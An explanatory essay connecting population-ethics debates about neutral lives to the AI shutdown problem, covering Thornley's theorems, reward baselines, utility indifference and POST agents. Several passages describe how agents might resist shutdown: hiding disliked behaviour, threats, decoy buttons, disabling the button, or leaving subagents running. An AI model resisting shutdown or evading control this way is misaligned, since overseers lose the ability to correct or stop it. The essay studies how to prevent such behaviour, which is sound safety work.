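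An unlimited gap is easier to explain than a limited one. If non-existence has no value for a person, we don't need to explain why some lives are comparable with it and others aren't, and the gap has no upper edge that could be vague. Nebel accordingly says that Bader's proposal avoids Broome's objections about arbitrariness and vagueness. But the proposal makes greediness as bad as it could be. Nearly every large policy changes how many people will live, so we could hardly ever say that one policy's outcome was better than another's. *Week 3*, a set of Oxford teaching notes, describes the general worry about treating populations as incommensurate as "either inconsistency, or too much incomparability". Bader's theory avoids the inconsistency by accepting a great deal of incomparability.

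### How much neutral lives can absorb

Limited gaps can also have extreme results if we add enough people. Thornley, in *Neutral-Set Views and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, classifies theories by whether one level of wellbeing is neutral or a whole range is, and by whether the levels that are neutral for the world are also neutral for the person living the life. Four of the resulting views have had defenders in print. With illustrative levels, they judge A and D as follows:

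| View | Neutral for the person | Neutral for the world | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 0 | 0 | D is better |
| Positive neutral level | 0 | 5 | A is better |
| Impersonal neutral range | 1 | 1 to 6 | incommensurate |
| Personal neutral range | 1 to 6 | 1 to 6 | incommensurate |

The total view ranks D higher, but it isn't greedy in Broome's sense, because it counts the fifth person's life as good rather than neutral. Only the two range views are greedy. Thornley gives an example with a range from 0 to 4 and one person at level 20. If we take one unit from her and add someone at level 2, the new world is incommensurate with the old one. We can repeat this as often as we like, and after 120 rounds she is at −100 and 120 people live at level 2. With a threshold of 0, the new world is worth 140 and the original 20. With a threshold of 4, the new world is worth −344 and the original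 16. Since the new world is better at one threshold and worse at the other, the two are incommensurate, and the new world is not worse.

Thornley then considers blank lives, which contain nothing good or bad, like a minute of dreamless sleep. If a blank life has level 0 and the neutral range runs from −1 to 1, a world of wonderful lives is no longer better than a world of agony once enough blank lives are added to it. For example, with a threshold of 1, a world with a million people at 100 and 201 million blank lives has a value of −102 million, while a world with a million people at −100 has a value of −101 million. Moving the range upwards doesn't help, because lives with some happiness and nothing bad in them are then neutral, and adding enough of them has the same effect.

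Rabinowicz's distinction still applies, since blank lives would be neutral without being strongly neutral. But the result is much harder to accept here than in the case of A and D. In that case, the fifth person gained five units between B and D, which explained why the fourth person's loss did not decide the comparison. A blank life contains no benefit to weigh against a loss.

A single neutral level would avoid greediness, but Thornley argues that it has an equally strange consequence. There would be two lives that differ only by two hangnails' worth of pain, yet enough of the better ones would outweigh any population of wonderful lives, and enough of the worse ones would be worse than any population of awful lives. He proposes instead that incomparability arises within lives. There is often no exact amount of pleasure that makes up for a given pain, so a life that mixes the two may be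 neither better nor worse than another.

Nebel considers a similar explanation of a neutral range that Rabinowicz also discusses, on which a life is neutral for the world if it is neither better nor worse for the person than non-existence. An imprecise exchange rate between good and bad could explain why some mixed lives are neutral, but not why a lizard's two minutes of mild pleasure would be, because the lizard's life contains nothing bad. Such imprecision is a better reason for a gap than the number of people alone, but it no longer supports the original intuition that simply happy lives are neutral too.

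### Neutrality about what we ought to do

Neutrality can also be defended as a claim about action. In his 1967 paper, Narveson wrote that having children is normally "a matter of moral indifference", though we have a duty not to have a child who would be miserable. Neither Broome's argument nor Rabinowicz's defence addresses claims of this kind.

The claim about our worlds might be that we may choose either A or B, ought to choose D over B, and ought to choose A over D because D harms the fourth person. These verdicts would be inconsistent if "ought to choose" meant "better". But what we ought to choose may depend on what else we could do, so transitivity doesn't apply in the same way. If all three worlds are available, we can choose A. B is permissible when A is the only alternative, but it becomes wrong when D is also available, because we could then do better for the same five people.

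Someone who follows these verdicts one choice at a time can still reach an outcome she ought not to have chosen directly. Starting from A, she may add a fifth person at level 1, which gives B. She then ought to transfer resources from the fourth person to the fifth, which gives D. Neither step is wrong, but she ought not to have gone straight from A to D. Cullity's three worlds are a harder case, because every option would be wrong if the rule against harming the person who exists in both worlds carried over from pairs to a choice among all three.

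*Week 3* raises other worries about theories that go straight to what we ought to do. Surely we ought to bring about a world of bliss rather than a world of hell, even if entirely different people would live in each. A rule about harming people who exist either way doesn't explain this, because no one would exist in both worlds. *Week 3* also expresses doubt that a rule that did explain it would be systematic, and cites Gustaf Arrhenius's work for the suspicion that the whole approach doesn't help.

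The "ought" reading does, however, show where Broome disagrees with the defenders of a neutral range. Rabinowicz quotes Broome as holding that if two options are incommensurate, it is not the case that we ought to choose one of them. If that is right, and goodness alone decides what we ought to do, then the verdict that D is not worse than A implies that we may choose D, and that the fourth person's loss gives nobody a decisive reason to prevent it. This is why Broome finds the verdict unacceptable when the losses are deaths from climate change.

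Rabinowicz leaves open how we should choose between incommensurate options. But his theory implies that preferring D is permissible, as well as leaving A and D unranked. On the rough equality view, the natural attitude is indifference, though Qizilbash quotes James Griffin's remark that such indifference has "an uneasiness about it". Bader's theory only leaves the two worlds unranked. If we have duties to existing people that don't depend on which world is better, choosing D could be wrong even if D is no worse than A.

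## Agents with complete preferences: at most one neutral reward per timestep

Broome's first argument against the intuition of neutrality was that if adding a person at a neutral level of wellbeing leaves the world exactly as good as before, at most one level can be neutral. We can try the same argument on an artificial agent by matching the parts of a world to the parts of a trajectory.

| Adding lives | Adding operating time |
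|---|---|
| world | trajectory |
| person | timestep |
| a person's lifetime wellbeing | the reward at a timestep |
| people who exist in both worlds | timesteps that happen whether or not the agent runs longer |
| one world is better than another | the agent prefers one trajectory to another |

World A, with four people at level 5, then corresponds to the trajectory [5, 5, 5, 5]. Adding a fifth person at level 6 corresponds to running for a fifth timestep with a reward of 6.

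The analogy is weakest where it matches a new person to a new timestep, because an extra timestep prolongs the run of an agent that already exists. We could just as well match the agent to a person and its whole trajectory to her life. Broome holds that living longer benefits a person if it makes her life as a whole better, and his wellbeing scale has a single level at which going on living is neither better nor worse for her. If an extra timestep is like an extra year of life, we should expect something like a single neutral reward. Few people find it intuitive that a wide range of rewards is neutral, but designers want an agent to have such a range for the practical reason that it would then leave its off switch alone.

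Timesteps also come in a fixed order, so every two-step trajectory consists of a first timestep and a second, whereas two worlds with the same number of people can contain different people. Cullity's example of three worlds, each containing a different pair of three possible people, therefore has no counterpart among trajectories. Because timesteps are ordered, an agent can also care more about early rewards than late ones. The analogue of being impartial between people is what Thornley calls being perfectly patient, which means being indifferent between any two trajectories that have the same rewards in a different order.

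None of this affects the argument for a single neutral level. The argument assumes that equality is transitive, which is part of the logic of ranking, whether we rank by goodness or by preference. It also assumes that the world with the fifth person at level 6 is better than the world with her at level 1. Broome gets this from the principle of personal good, which is about what is good for people. For an agent, we need only assume that it prefers a higher reward at a timestep when everything else is the same, since an agent without that preference would not be trying to do well by its own goal.

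The greediness argument depends more on the comparison with people. For people, the argument requires one person's gain to outweigh another's loss, which is a moral judgement that some people dispute. An agent that accepts a lower reward now for a higher one later makes the corresponding trade without any moral difficulty. But Broome's complaint that a bad thing and a neutral thing should add up to a bad thing is about goodness, so applying it to preferences requires a separate argument.

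### Two rewards that cannot both be neutral

Suppose we want an agent with complete preferences to be neutral about a second timestep whenever the reward there is between 4 and 6. Such an agent has no preference gaps, so it lacks a preference between two trajectories only if it values them equally.

1. The agent values [5] and [5, 4] equally, because 4 is in the neutral range.
2. It values [5] and [5, 6] equally, because 6 is also in the range.
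3. So, by transitivity, it values [5, 4] and [5, 6] equally.
4. But it prefers [5, 6], which has a higher reward at the second timestep and the same reward at the first.

The agent can be neutral about at most one of these rewards. If 4 is neutral, the agent prefers [5, 6] to [5] and has a reason to keep running. If 6 is neutral, it prefers [5] to [5, 4] and has a reason to stop.

Thornley proves this for any short trajectory and any two longer ones, provided that the agent prefers one of the longer ones to the other. He also shows how many preferences the agent must have, using an example in which its job is to discover facts. Its run may be short or long, and in either case it may discover from 0 to 5 facts, so there are 36 pairs of one short run and one long run. If the agent always prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length, it can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36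 pairs.

An agent that cares only about how many facts it discovers reaches this maximum, because it values a short run and a long run equally when they produce the same number. In the other pairs, it prefers the long run 15 times and the short run 15 times. This agent is already neutral about operating time in one sense, since it doesn't care about running longer for its own sake. But it will still want to run longer whenever it expects to discover more facts that way, and it usually will expect to.

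An agent with complete preferences could have a neutral range if it ignored some of its rewards. If it cared only about the first timestep, it would value [5], [5, 4] and [5, 6] equally. But it would have no reason to do its job well at the second timestep. Thornley accepts that designers could make agents less discriminating in this way, but he thinks this would make them much less useful.

Complete preferences are also easy to produce with standard training. Agents often learn in Markov decision processes, where an agent can always tell which state it is in and every action in a state earns a numerical reward. An agent in such an environment can always do as well as possible by settling on one action for each state. Thornley points out that an agent that learns to do this has complete preferences on his definition, because its choices in a given state never vary.

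### Where common rules put the neutral level

Designers usually rank trajectories by adding up their rewards. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis", according to which we can think of any goal or purpose as maximizing the expected sum of a reward the agent receives. Designers could also use the average reward, or subtract a fixed baseline c from each timestep's reward before adding. Suppose an agent has the trajectory [4, 4] and we add a third timestep with reward r.

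- **Sum:** the value goes from 8 to 8 + r, so r is neutral if it is 0.
- **Average:** the value goes from 4 to (8 + r)/3, which is still 4 if r is 4.
- **Sum above a baseline:** the value goes from 8 − 2c to 8 + r − 3c, which are equal if r is c.

With a baseline of 2, the rules give these values:

| Rule | [4, 4] | [4, 4, 0] | [4, 4, 2] | [4, 4, 4] | [4, 4, 6] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 8 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
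| Average | 4 | 2.67 | 3.33 | 4 | 4.67 |
| Sum above a baseline of 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |

The three rules correspond to total utilitarianism, average utilitarianism and Broome's own theory. In each row, the value keeps rising as the third reward rises, so it equals the value of [4, 4] for at most one third reward. Discounting later rewards doesn't change this. If the third reward counts for half as much, it adds r/2 to the sum, which is still zero only when r is zero. The agent may also be unable to get a neutral reward. For example, if all its rewards are positive, an agent that adds them up prefers every extra timestep.

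Under averaging, the neutral reward depends on the rewards so far. It is 4 after [4, 4] and 9 after [9]. After one timestep at 9, an averaging agent would prefer shutting down to continuing at 8, and after one timestep at 1, it would prefer continuing at 2 to shutting down. This dependence on the past is the counterpart of Broome's Stone Age objection to average utilitarianism.

The baseline rule looks more useful to a designer. Subtracting c from the reward at every timestep takes the same total from any two trajectories of the same length, so it doesn't change which of them the agent prefers. A designer could therefore adjust c to change how strongly the agent prefers to keep running, without changing what it tries to do in the time it has.

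But the designer would have to keep adjusting c. Suppose that c is 4 and the agent expects a reward of 4 at each of the next ten timesteps, so it has no preference about whether they happen. Then it finds a slightly better way of working that earns 4.1 per timestep. The ten timesteps are now worth one unit of reward to it, and it would give up anything less than that to secure them. If it instead earned slightly less than 4 per timestep, it would give up some reward to avoid them.

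### Positive and negative rewards

A baseline can matter even when nobody chose it deliberately. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) studied AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent that can learn any environment a computer could simulate. AIXI's probabilities for what it will observe next may add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying, after which it observes nothing and takes no actions.

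They prove that an agent that maximizes expected future reward treats dying in this sense exactly like entering a state it can never leave, where the reward is always 0. Nobody has to program in this value for death, because a future that doesn't happen adds nothing to the sum.

Martin and colleagues then consider a version of the agent that already knows its environment. If its rewards are never negative and it has some option with a future worth more than nothing, it will not take an action that leads to certain immediate death. If its rewards are all negative, it will take such an action whenever it can. Death is the worst possible outcome under the standard reward range of 0 to 1, but the best if the range is shifted to −1 to 0.

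For example, suppose the agent expects a reward of 0.9 at each of ten more timesteps. Continuing is worth 9 and dying is worth 0, so it continues. If we subtract 1 from every reward, continuing is worth −1 and dying is still worth 0. The agent now prefers to die, even though its work is going as well as before and nearly as well as it could.

This is unusual because subtracting the same number from every reward normally has no effect on what an agent does. Every option loses the same total if all of them lead to the same number of timesteps, but options that lead to fewer timesteps lose less. The shift is therefore equivalent to the baseline rule with a baseline of 1. Designers can avoid the effect by representing death as a state with its own reward and shifting that reward along with the others.

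The theorems cover certain immediate death, so they don't show how the agent would treat a small risk of shutdown. Martin and colleagues also warn that AIXI can't be computed and that real agents may behave differently. Even within the theory, an agent that has to learn about its environment is harder to predict. AIXI never observes its own death, so each time it survives a risk, it lowers its estimate of the chance of dying on its present course. That estimate shrinks towards zero whatever the true chance is, though AIXI may still believe that acting differently would kill it. Such an agent might do little to prevent a shutdown it doesn't expect, however much it would prefer to keep running.

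Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards could serve as a safety measure, since an agent that wanted to die would destroy itself once it was competent enough, instead of making itself more and more intelligent. They admit that such an agent would itself be dangerous. Goldstein sees a further advantage in shutdown-seeking agents, because an attempt to shut down would warn people that the agent had dangerous capabilities. Neither proposal makes an agent neutral about its operating time.

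### From preferring a longer run to protecting it

An agent might prefer to keep running but do nothing about it. Thornley gives conditions under which it would act. He considers a situation where the agent can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to cause them to press it. The agent's choice affects the chance that the button is pressed, but not what follows if it is pressed or if it isn't. His First Theorem applies to agents that satisfy six conditions.

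- The agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what other lotteries are available.
- Its preferences are transitive.
- It thinks at least one timestep ahead, and judges its present actions by what it predicts it would then get or choose.
- It is indifferent between trajectories that differ only in whether it tried to interfere with the button.
- Shifting probability between outcomes that it values equally makes no difference to it.
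- It prefers one lottery to another exactly when it prefers a higher chance of the first and a lower chance of the second.

Such an agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one.

The Second Theorem concerns how often the agent will have one of these preferences. It assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive and don't depend on what else is available. Thornley proves that if such an agent lacks a preference between two lotteries, it prefers any improved version of either one to the other, and prefers either one to any worsened version of the other. This extends the contradiction about [5], [5, 4] and [5, 6] to a general result that covers uncertain outcomes.

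The two theorems leave the designer with what Thornley calls a knife edge. An agent that values a short run and a long run exactly equally has no reason to interfere with the button. If the long run gets better or the short run gets worse, the agent has a reason to prevent shutdown. If the long run gets worse or the short run gets better, it has a reason to seek shutdown. Rewards change with every new opportunity and setback, so an agent would rarely stay indifferent for long.

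Thornley's Third Theorem addresses whether the time and effort it takes to interfere with a shutdown button would be enough to stop an agent from doing so. It adds two assumptions to the conditions of the Second Theorem: the agent cares only about its rewards and when it shuts down, and it is at least minimally patient, so that it will sometimes accept less now for more later. A patient fact-discovering agent might prefer [0, 101] to [50, 0], since it discovers 101 facts instead of 50. If a timestep without any discoveries is neutral for it, it values [50, 0] and [50] equally. It therefore prefers [0, 101] to [50], so it would give up 50 facts at the first timestep in order to be running at the second.

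An agent that is indifferent between two particular runs of different lengths will still give up reward to influence its shutdown in other cases. Take an agent that subtracts a baseline of 4 from each reward and adds up the results. It values [5] and [5, 4] equally, at 1. But it values [4, 6] at 2, so it would choose [4, 6] over [5], giving up one unit at the first timestep to get a second timestep with a reward of 6. It values [6, 2] at 0, so it would also choose [5] over [6, 2], giving up one unit at the first timestep to avoid a second timestep with a reward of 2.

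The more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice in this way. Thornley considers making agents impatient by discounting later rewards during training. He thinks this has some promise, but an agent has to be patient to be very useful, and designers would need to ensure that interfering always required a larger sacrifice than the agent was willing to make.

### Agents that dislike interfering

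The fourth condition of the First Theorem is the easiest to doubt. It rules out an agent that dislikes interfering with the button, and designers could try to train an agent to have that dislike. Thornley doubts that they could rely on this training. An agent can prevent shutdown in many ways, such as by hiding behaviour that people wouldn't like, making threats, or building a decoy button. If training penalized only some of these, the agent might learn to dislike only those. It might also learn a dislike that was strong enough to stop it from interfering in training, but not when it had unusually much to gain.

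Thornley argues that nobody understands present systems well enough to check whether the training has succeeded, though this doesn't show that it would fail. If he is right, a dislike of interfering may still be useful, but it would be better not to depend on it alone.

Thorstad thinks that the First Theorem overlooks a familiar way of being obedient. When his dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, it would rather eat it, but drops it when asked. Thorstad explains this by distinguishing between conditional and unconditional preferences. An agent might likewise prefer to keep running in general but prefer to shut down if someone asks it to. Thorstad also argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce performance, which may or may not be worthwhile.

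A preference like this would explain why the agent obeys a request, but it's less clear that it would stop the agent from preventing the request. A dog that reliably drops things when asked may still learn to eat them out of sight. In Thornley's situation, the agent acts before anyone has pressed the button, so its choice depends on how it compares a future in which it receives the request and obeys with one in which it never receives a request. If it prefers the second, it has a reason to keep people from asking. It would lack that reason only if it disliked preventing requests or valued the two futures equally.

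### Holding an agent on the knife edge

Designers could also try to arrange the equality deliberately. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) give an agent one utility function for its ordinary goal and another for shutting down, which applies instead if somebody presses the shutdown button. The designers then have to decide how much utility the agent gets for shutting down after a press.

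Suppose the agent gets 10 if it leaves the button alone and nobody presses it, and there is a 50% chance that somebody will. By spending one unit of its ordinary utility, it can change the chance of a press to 10% or to 90%. If shutting down after a press is worth s, its expected utilities are

- leave: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5s = 5 + 0.5s
- prevent: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1s = 8.1 + 0.1s
- cause: 0.1 × 9 + 0.9s = 0.9 + 0.9s

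The agent tries to prevent a press if s is below 7.75 and tries to cause one if s is above 10.25. Soares and colleagues prove more generally that, for any way of interfering at some loss to the agent, preventing a press is worthwhile if s is low enough, and causing one is worthwhile if s is high enough.

The agent leaves the button alone when s is between 7.75 and 10.25. This range narrows as interfering reduces the agent's utility by less. If interfering reduces it by only 0.01, s has to be between about 9.98 and 10.00, and if interfering doesn't reduce it at all, s has to be exactly 10. Soares and colleagues therefore set s equal to the most utility the agent could get if nobody pressed the button. The designers would have to know that amount, which changes whenever the agent's prospects do.

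Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed a correction that adjusts automatically. He imagines someone sitting with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI system at the first sign that it has turned against people. If the system cares whether the explosives go off, it has a reason to seize the detonator. Armstrong's method starts from the system's existing utility function, u, and changes it only for outcomes in which the explosives go off. For those outcomes, the new utility is

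v = u − (expected u if they go off) + (expected u if they don't)

where both expectations start from the same history up to that moment. On average, the system then gets as much utility if the explosives go off as if they don't. Armstrong proves that its earlier decisions will not depend on how likely the explosion is. The designers don't need to understand what u values, which is the main attraction, since nobody would need a detonator if they already knew that the system's goals were safe.

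Suppose an agent that adds up its rewards will have the trajectory [5] if it is shut down and [5, 4] if it isn't. The correction adds 4 to the value of [5], so both are worth 9. If the second reward would be 6 instead, the correction adds 6, and both are worth 11. The agent is indifferent between [5] and [5, 4] in the first situation and between [5] and [5, 6] in the second, although it prefers [5, 6] to [5, 4].

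The contradiction doesn't arise for Armstrong's agent, because it has no fixed ranking that includes [5]. How much it values an early shutdown depends on what it would otherwise have got. As Thornley points out, the agent therefore violates the condition that preferences don't depend on what else is available. His proposal, POST, keeps that condition and gives up completeness. Armstrong's agent still has only one neutral reward in each situation, but the correction adjusts that reward to match the agent's prospects.

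Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) later developed a family of such methods in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*. One aim is to let rewards depend on an event without giving the agent a motive to change the event's probability, as an off switch requires. Other aims are to make agents behave as if some event could never happen, and to replace one reward function with another as if the agent had not seen the change coming.

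Thornley thinks Armstrong's approach shows some promise, but notes that Soares and colleagues found several ways these agents fail to be shutdownable. For one, an agent that is indifferent to whether the button is pressed has no reason to keep it working. Soares and colleagues want an agent to repair a broken shutdown button, or at least report it. If the agent in the example expects 9 whether or not it is shut down, and repairing the button would lose it one unit, it will leave the button broken. It would also disable a working button if that helped with its task. Armstrong expects an indifferent system to leave the detonator alone because a plan to turn against people is simpler without seizing it, but this reason applies only when seizing it would be extra work.

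Indifference to a press of the shutdown button also doesn't guarantee that everything stops. *Human Control* (2023) models the agent's decision to obey separately from whether the agent and any subagents it has created have shut down. An agent could be indifferent to the button, obey when someone pressed it, and leave behind a subagent that carried on with the work. To rule this out, Soares and colleagues separately require that an agent should have an incentive to build other agents only if those agents also obey shutdown commands.

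Armstrong recommends using the method with an event whose probability stays fixed, like a quantum measurement. The probability that a person will press a button can change, because the agent can learn about the decision in advance and influence it. If the agent became certain that someone would press the button, the correction would depend on the average utility of outcomes the agent considered impossible, and calculating that average would mean dividing zero by zero. Armstrong also warns that a system that redesigns itself may not preserve the effect of the correction. It would probably stay indifferent to the event, but it might change its utilities in situations where the event never comes up, which would give it new reasons to turn against people in those situations.

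## Agents with preference gaps: how neutrality about length can be consistent

The knife edge exists only for agents with complete preferences, so Thornley treats his theorems as a guide to a solution, which is to train agents to have preference gaps. Under POST, an agent has preferences between many pairs of same-length trajectories but none between trajectories of different lengths, so if it were offered a short run or a long one, it would sometimes choose one and sometimes the other.

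A POST agent has no preference between [5] and either [5, 4] or [5, 6], yet it prefers [5, 6] to [5, 4]. An agent with complete preferences cannot combine these attitudes, but they are consistent for a POST agent because it has a preference gap between [5] and each longer trajectory, and gaps, unlike exact equality, are not transitive. The ice-cream shop example has the same pattern, with [5] as the pistachio, [5, 4] as the mint and [5, 6] as the mint with chocolate chips.

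The gaps in POST are much larger than the gap in the ice-cream shop, because no second reward, however high or low, would give a POST agent a preference between [5] and the longer run. Thornley calls POST an analogue of Bader's utilitarianism, which compares only populations of the same size. He sees no reason why gaps should have a maximum size if they are possible at all. Broome's demand for an explanation of incommensurateness is easy to meet here, because someone trained the agent to have the gap.

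Thornley offers POST as a third line of defence, after training agents that always do what we want and training agents that dislike resisting shutdown. The first two depend on complicated human preferences. For example, an agent has to learn that avoiding early shutdown by manipulating its user counts as resisting shutdown, but avoiding it by satisfying the user does not. POST requires only that the agent treat runs of different lengths in a certain way, whatever else it wants. Thornley thinks training is more likely to succeed with such a simple condition.

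Standard training tends to produce complete preferences, so designers have to change it. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) give agents a lower reward for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length. If the agent cannot see or remember which lengths it chose before, it can vary them only by choosing at random. Thornley also argues that an agent can keep its preference gaps and avoid money pumps, series of trades like the stamp collector's, by making a plan and sticking to it.

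### From trajectories to lotteries

POST is about trajectories, but deployed agents choose between lotteries. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024) still supports training on trajectories, because POST, together with conditions that advanced agents will probably satisfy, implies that an agent choosing between lotteries won't give anything up to change how long it is likely to run.

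Thornley first sorts pairs of lotteries by which lengths they make possible. Suppose one lottery gives a run of length 1 with probability 0.6 and length 2 with probability 0.4, and another gives the same two lengths with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. He calls these same-length lotteries because they have the same possible lengths, however much the probabilities differ. A lottery that is certain to give length 1 shares only that length with them, and a lottery over lengths 3 and 4 shares none.

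The next condition is that the agent has preferences only between same-length lotteries. Designers could train agents to satisfy it directly, but Thornley also derives it from POST.

The easy case is two lotteries with no trajectory length in common. He assumes that if an agent prefers one lottery to another, it prefers at least one possible trajectory of the first to at least one possible trajectory of the second. Here, any two trajectories drawn from different lotteries differ in length, so by POST the agent has no preference between them. It therefore has no preference between the lotteries.

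Lotteries that share only some lengths are harder. Suppose an agent wants money for its user. One option gives $3 and a short run for certain. The other gives $2 and a short run with probability 2/3, and $5 and a long run with probability 1/3. We might expect the agent to prefer the first option, because that option probably gives a better trajectory and never gives one the agent likes less. But consider six options like these, whose results depend on which of three equally likely states the world is in.

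| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3, short | $3, short | $3, short |
| 2 | $2, short | $2, short | $5, long |
| 3 | $1, short | $4, long | $4, long |
| 4 | $3, long | $3, long | $3, long |
| 5 | $5, short | $2, long | $2, long |
| 6 | $4, short | $4, short | $1, long |

Compared with the option below it, each option gives a preferred trajectory in two states and a trajectory of a different length in the remaining state. Option 6 compares with option 1 in the same way. So if the agent preferred option 1 to option 2 for this reason, it would also prefer 2 to 3, and so on down to 5 over 6, and it would prefer 6 to 1.

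Thornley assumes that the agent's preferences never form a cycle. He also assumes that an agent with any preferences between partly overlapping lotteries would have them in the clearest cases, where it is very likely to get something it prefers and sure not to get something it likes less. In the table, "very likely" means a probability of 2/3, but with more states he can build a similar cycle for any probability below 1. The agent must therefore have no preferences between partly overlapping lotteries. Cullity's three worlds had no counterpart among trajectories, but this cycle of lotteries closely resembles them. In both, each comparison depends only on the part where the two options are comparable.

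The assumption about the clearest cases might be false, since an agent could have a few preferences of this kind without having all of them. That would weaken the argument about shutdown only slightly, because the next proof uses only the result about lotteries with no length in common.

### Paying to change the odds

Suppose an ice-cream shop gives you a free scoop and spins a wheel to decide the flavour. You have no preference between the flavours on the wheel. The server offers to bias the wheel towards one of them for a dollar. Thornley thinks you would turn the offer down, whether you valued the flavours exactly equally or had preference gaps between them. You would also turn it down if you had to pay only when one of the flavours came up, or if, instead of charging you, the server made one of the flavours blander.

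He calls the general condition "If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts". Let lottery X give the outcomes X₁, …, Xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, and let lottery Y give Y₁, …, Yₙ with probabilities q₁, …, qₙ. All the probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, and each outcome may itself be a lottery. The agent prefers X to Y if

- it has no preference between any two of X₁, …, Xₙ,
- it prefers at least one of them to the matching outcome of Y, and
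- for each of the others, it either prefers X's outcome to Y's or is exactly indifferent between them.

The shift is the change in probabilities from p to q, and the drawback is that Y's outcomes are in some way worse.

Thornley gives two further reasons to expect this of competent agents. Imagine that on Mondays you may choose a flavour or spin the wheel, and on Tuesdays you have to spin but may bribe the server. It would be odd to spin on Mondays and bribe on Tuesdays, because if you care which flavour you get, you should choose it on Monday, and if you don't, the bribe is wasted.

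The other reason comes from training. An agent that fetches coffee may pick at random between two identical cups, and its user won't mind. If it paid the barista to hand it the cup on the right, it would waste the user's money, and training would discourage that. This reason is weaker for operating time. A POST agent picks at random between short and long runs because its designers want it to, but its user may well prefer the long ones. Ordinary training to please the user could then reward the agent for spending resources to make a long run more likely, so designers might have to train against such spending deliberately.

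### The Neutrality condition

Under the Neutrality condition, an agent never accepts a less preferred outcome in order to shift probability between trajectory-lengths. More exactly, suppose X and Y are same-length lotteries. If the agent prefers what X gives it to what Y gives it at one or more possible lengths, and has the same preference or is indifferent at every other possible length, then it always chooses X over Y. Thornley earlier used a similar condition called "Timestep Dominance".

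The proof combines the two previous conditions.

1. Divide X by length. X₁ is the lottery that X amounts to if the run has the shortest possible length, X₂ is what it amounts to at the next length, and so on. Divide Y in the same way. The pieces match up, because X and Y make the same lengths possible.
2. Any two pieces of X have no length in common, so the agent has no preference between them.
3. By assumption, at least one piece of Y is worse than the matching piece of X, and none is better.
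4. Y therefore differs from X by a costly shift between outcomes among which the agent has no preference, so the agent prefers X.

Thornley illustrates the result with an agent that cares only about making paperclips, a standard example of a system whose goals have gone wrong. The numbers in brackets are the paperclips it makes at each timestep. If the agent allows shutdown, it gets [1] with probability 0.9 and [1, 2] with probability 0.1. If it resists, it loses the first paperclip but is likely to reach a second timestep, so it gets [0] with probability 0.1 and [0, 2] with probability 0.9.

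| Action | Total if the run is short | Total if the run is long | Probability of a long run | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes its expected total of paperclips resists shutdown. An agent that satisfies the Neutrality condition allows shutdown, because allowing it yields one more paperclip than resisting does, in both a short run and a long run. This result doesn't require correcting the agent's goal, which is still only to make paperclips.

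POST alone would not stop an agent from resisting shutdown. An agent could treat length as Rabinowicz's cautious person treats thresholds. It would consider every possible fixed bonus or penalty for a long run, and prefer one lottery to another only if its expected total was higher under every one of them. This agent satisfies POST, since a bonus cancels out between runs of the same length but can reverse any ranking between runs of different lengths. With no bonus, resisting is ahead by 1.8 to 1.2. With a penalty of 1 for a long run, allowing is ahead by 1.1 to 0.9. The agent therefore has no preference between them, and on Thornley's definition it would sometimes resist. The condition against costly shifts rules this out, so the case for that condition matters as much as the case for POST. In unpublished work that Thornley describes, Sami Petersen replaces it with another condition, which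 roughly requires an agent to prefer one lottery to another if the first does at least as well within each group of comparable trajectories and better within some group. The cautious agent violates this condition too.

Thorstad objects that neutral agents reason like someone with a bad argument for not paying taxes. Either he will go to jail or he won't, and in each case he would be better off with the money, so he concludes that he shouldn't pay. He ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Similarly, a neutral agent does as well as it can at each length but ignores that its choice affects the length.

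Thornley discusses a similar example from the decision theorist James Joyce, in which a shady character asks for $10 to protect your parked car. Whether or not your windscreen gets smashed, you would rather have kept the $10. But you should still pay, because paying makes a smashed windscreen less likely. Thornley replies that this reasoning assumes you prefer losing $10 and having an intact windscreen to keeping $10 and having a smashed one. The paperclip agent has no such preference, because it doesn't prefer [0, 2] to [1]. This answers the charge that the agent has made a mistake given its preferences, but Thorstad can still say that it has the wrong preferences, since an agent can often do more good by running longer.

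The argument also needs Allow and Resist to be same-length lotteries. If the agent were certain that resisting would work, Resist would give only long runs, while Allow could give short or long ones. The agent would then have no preference between them and would sometimes resist. Thornley answers that competent agents are never certain of such things. If an agent learns by conditioning on its evidence and gives some length probability zero, it can never raise that probability. It might even accept a bet in which it would lose everything if the run had that length and win nothing otherwise.

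This is a good reason not to be certain, but it makes the agent's behaviour very sensitive to tiny probabilities. The agent always allows shutdown if resisting has a one in a billion chance of failing, but chooses at random if it rounds that chance down to zero.

### When resisting shutdown is costly

In the paperclip example, resisting shutdown loses the agent a paperclip at either length. To extend the argument to resistance in general, Thornley assumes that for every way of resisting shutdown in a situation, the agent has some way of allowing it that is better at one or more possible lengths and at least as good at the rest. He also assumes that an agent with more than two options never picks one it likes less than another available option, and picks at random among those that remain. The Neutrality condition then implies that the agent never resists in such a situation, because each way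 of resisting is worse than some way of allowing shutdown. A parallel argument shows that the agent never seeks shutdown when seeking it would lose the agent something.

Thornley thinks that resisting shutdown almost always takes at least a little time, energy or computing power that the agent could have spent on making paperclips. This assumption would fail for an agent that valued resistance for its own sake, so designers have to avoid giving an agent that preference. They can also give the agent an aversion to resisting. Even an aversion too weak or patchy to rely on alone would help, because it would make resisting slightly worse at every length. People could also promise to stop trading with agents that they catch resisting.

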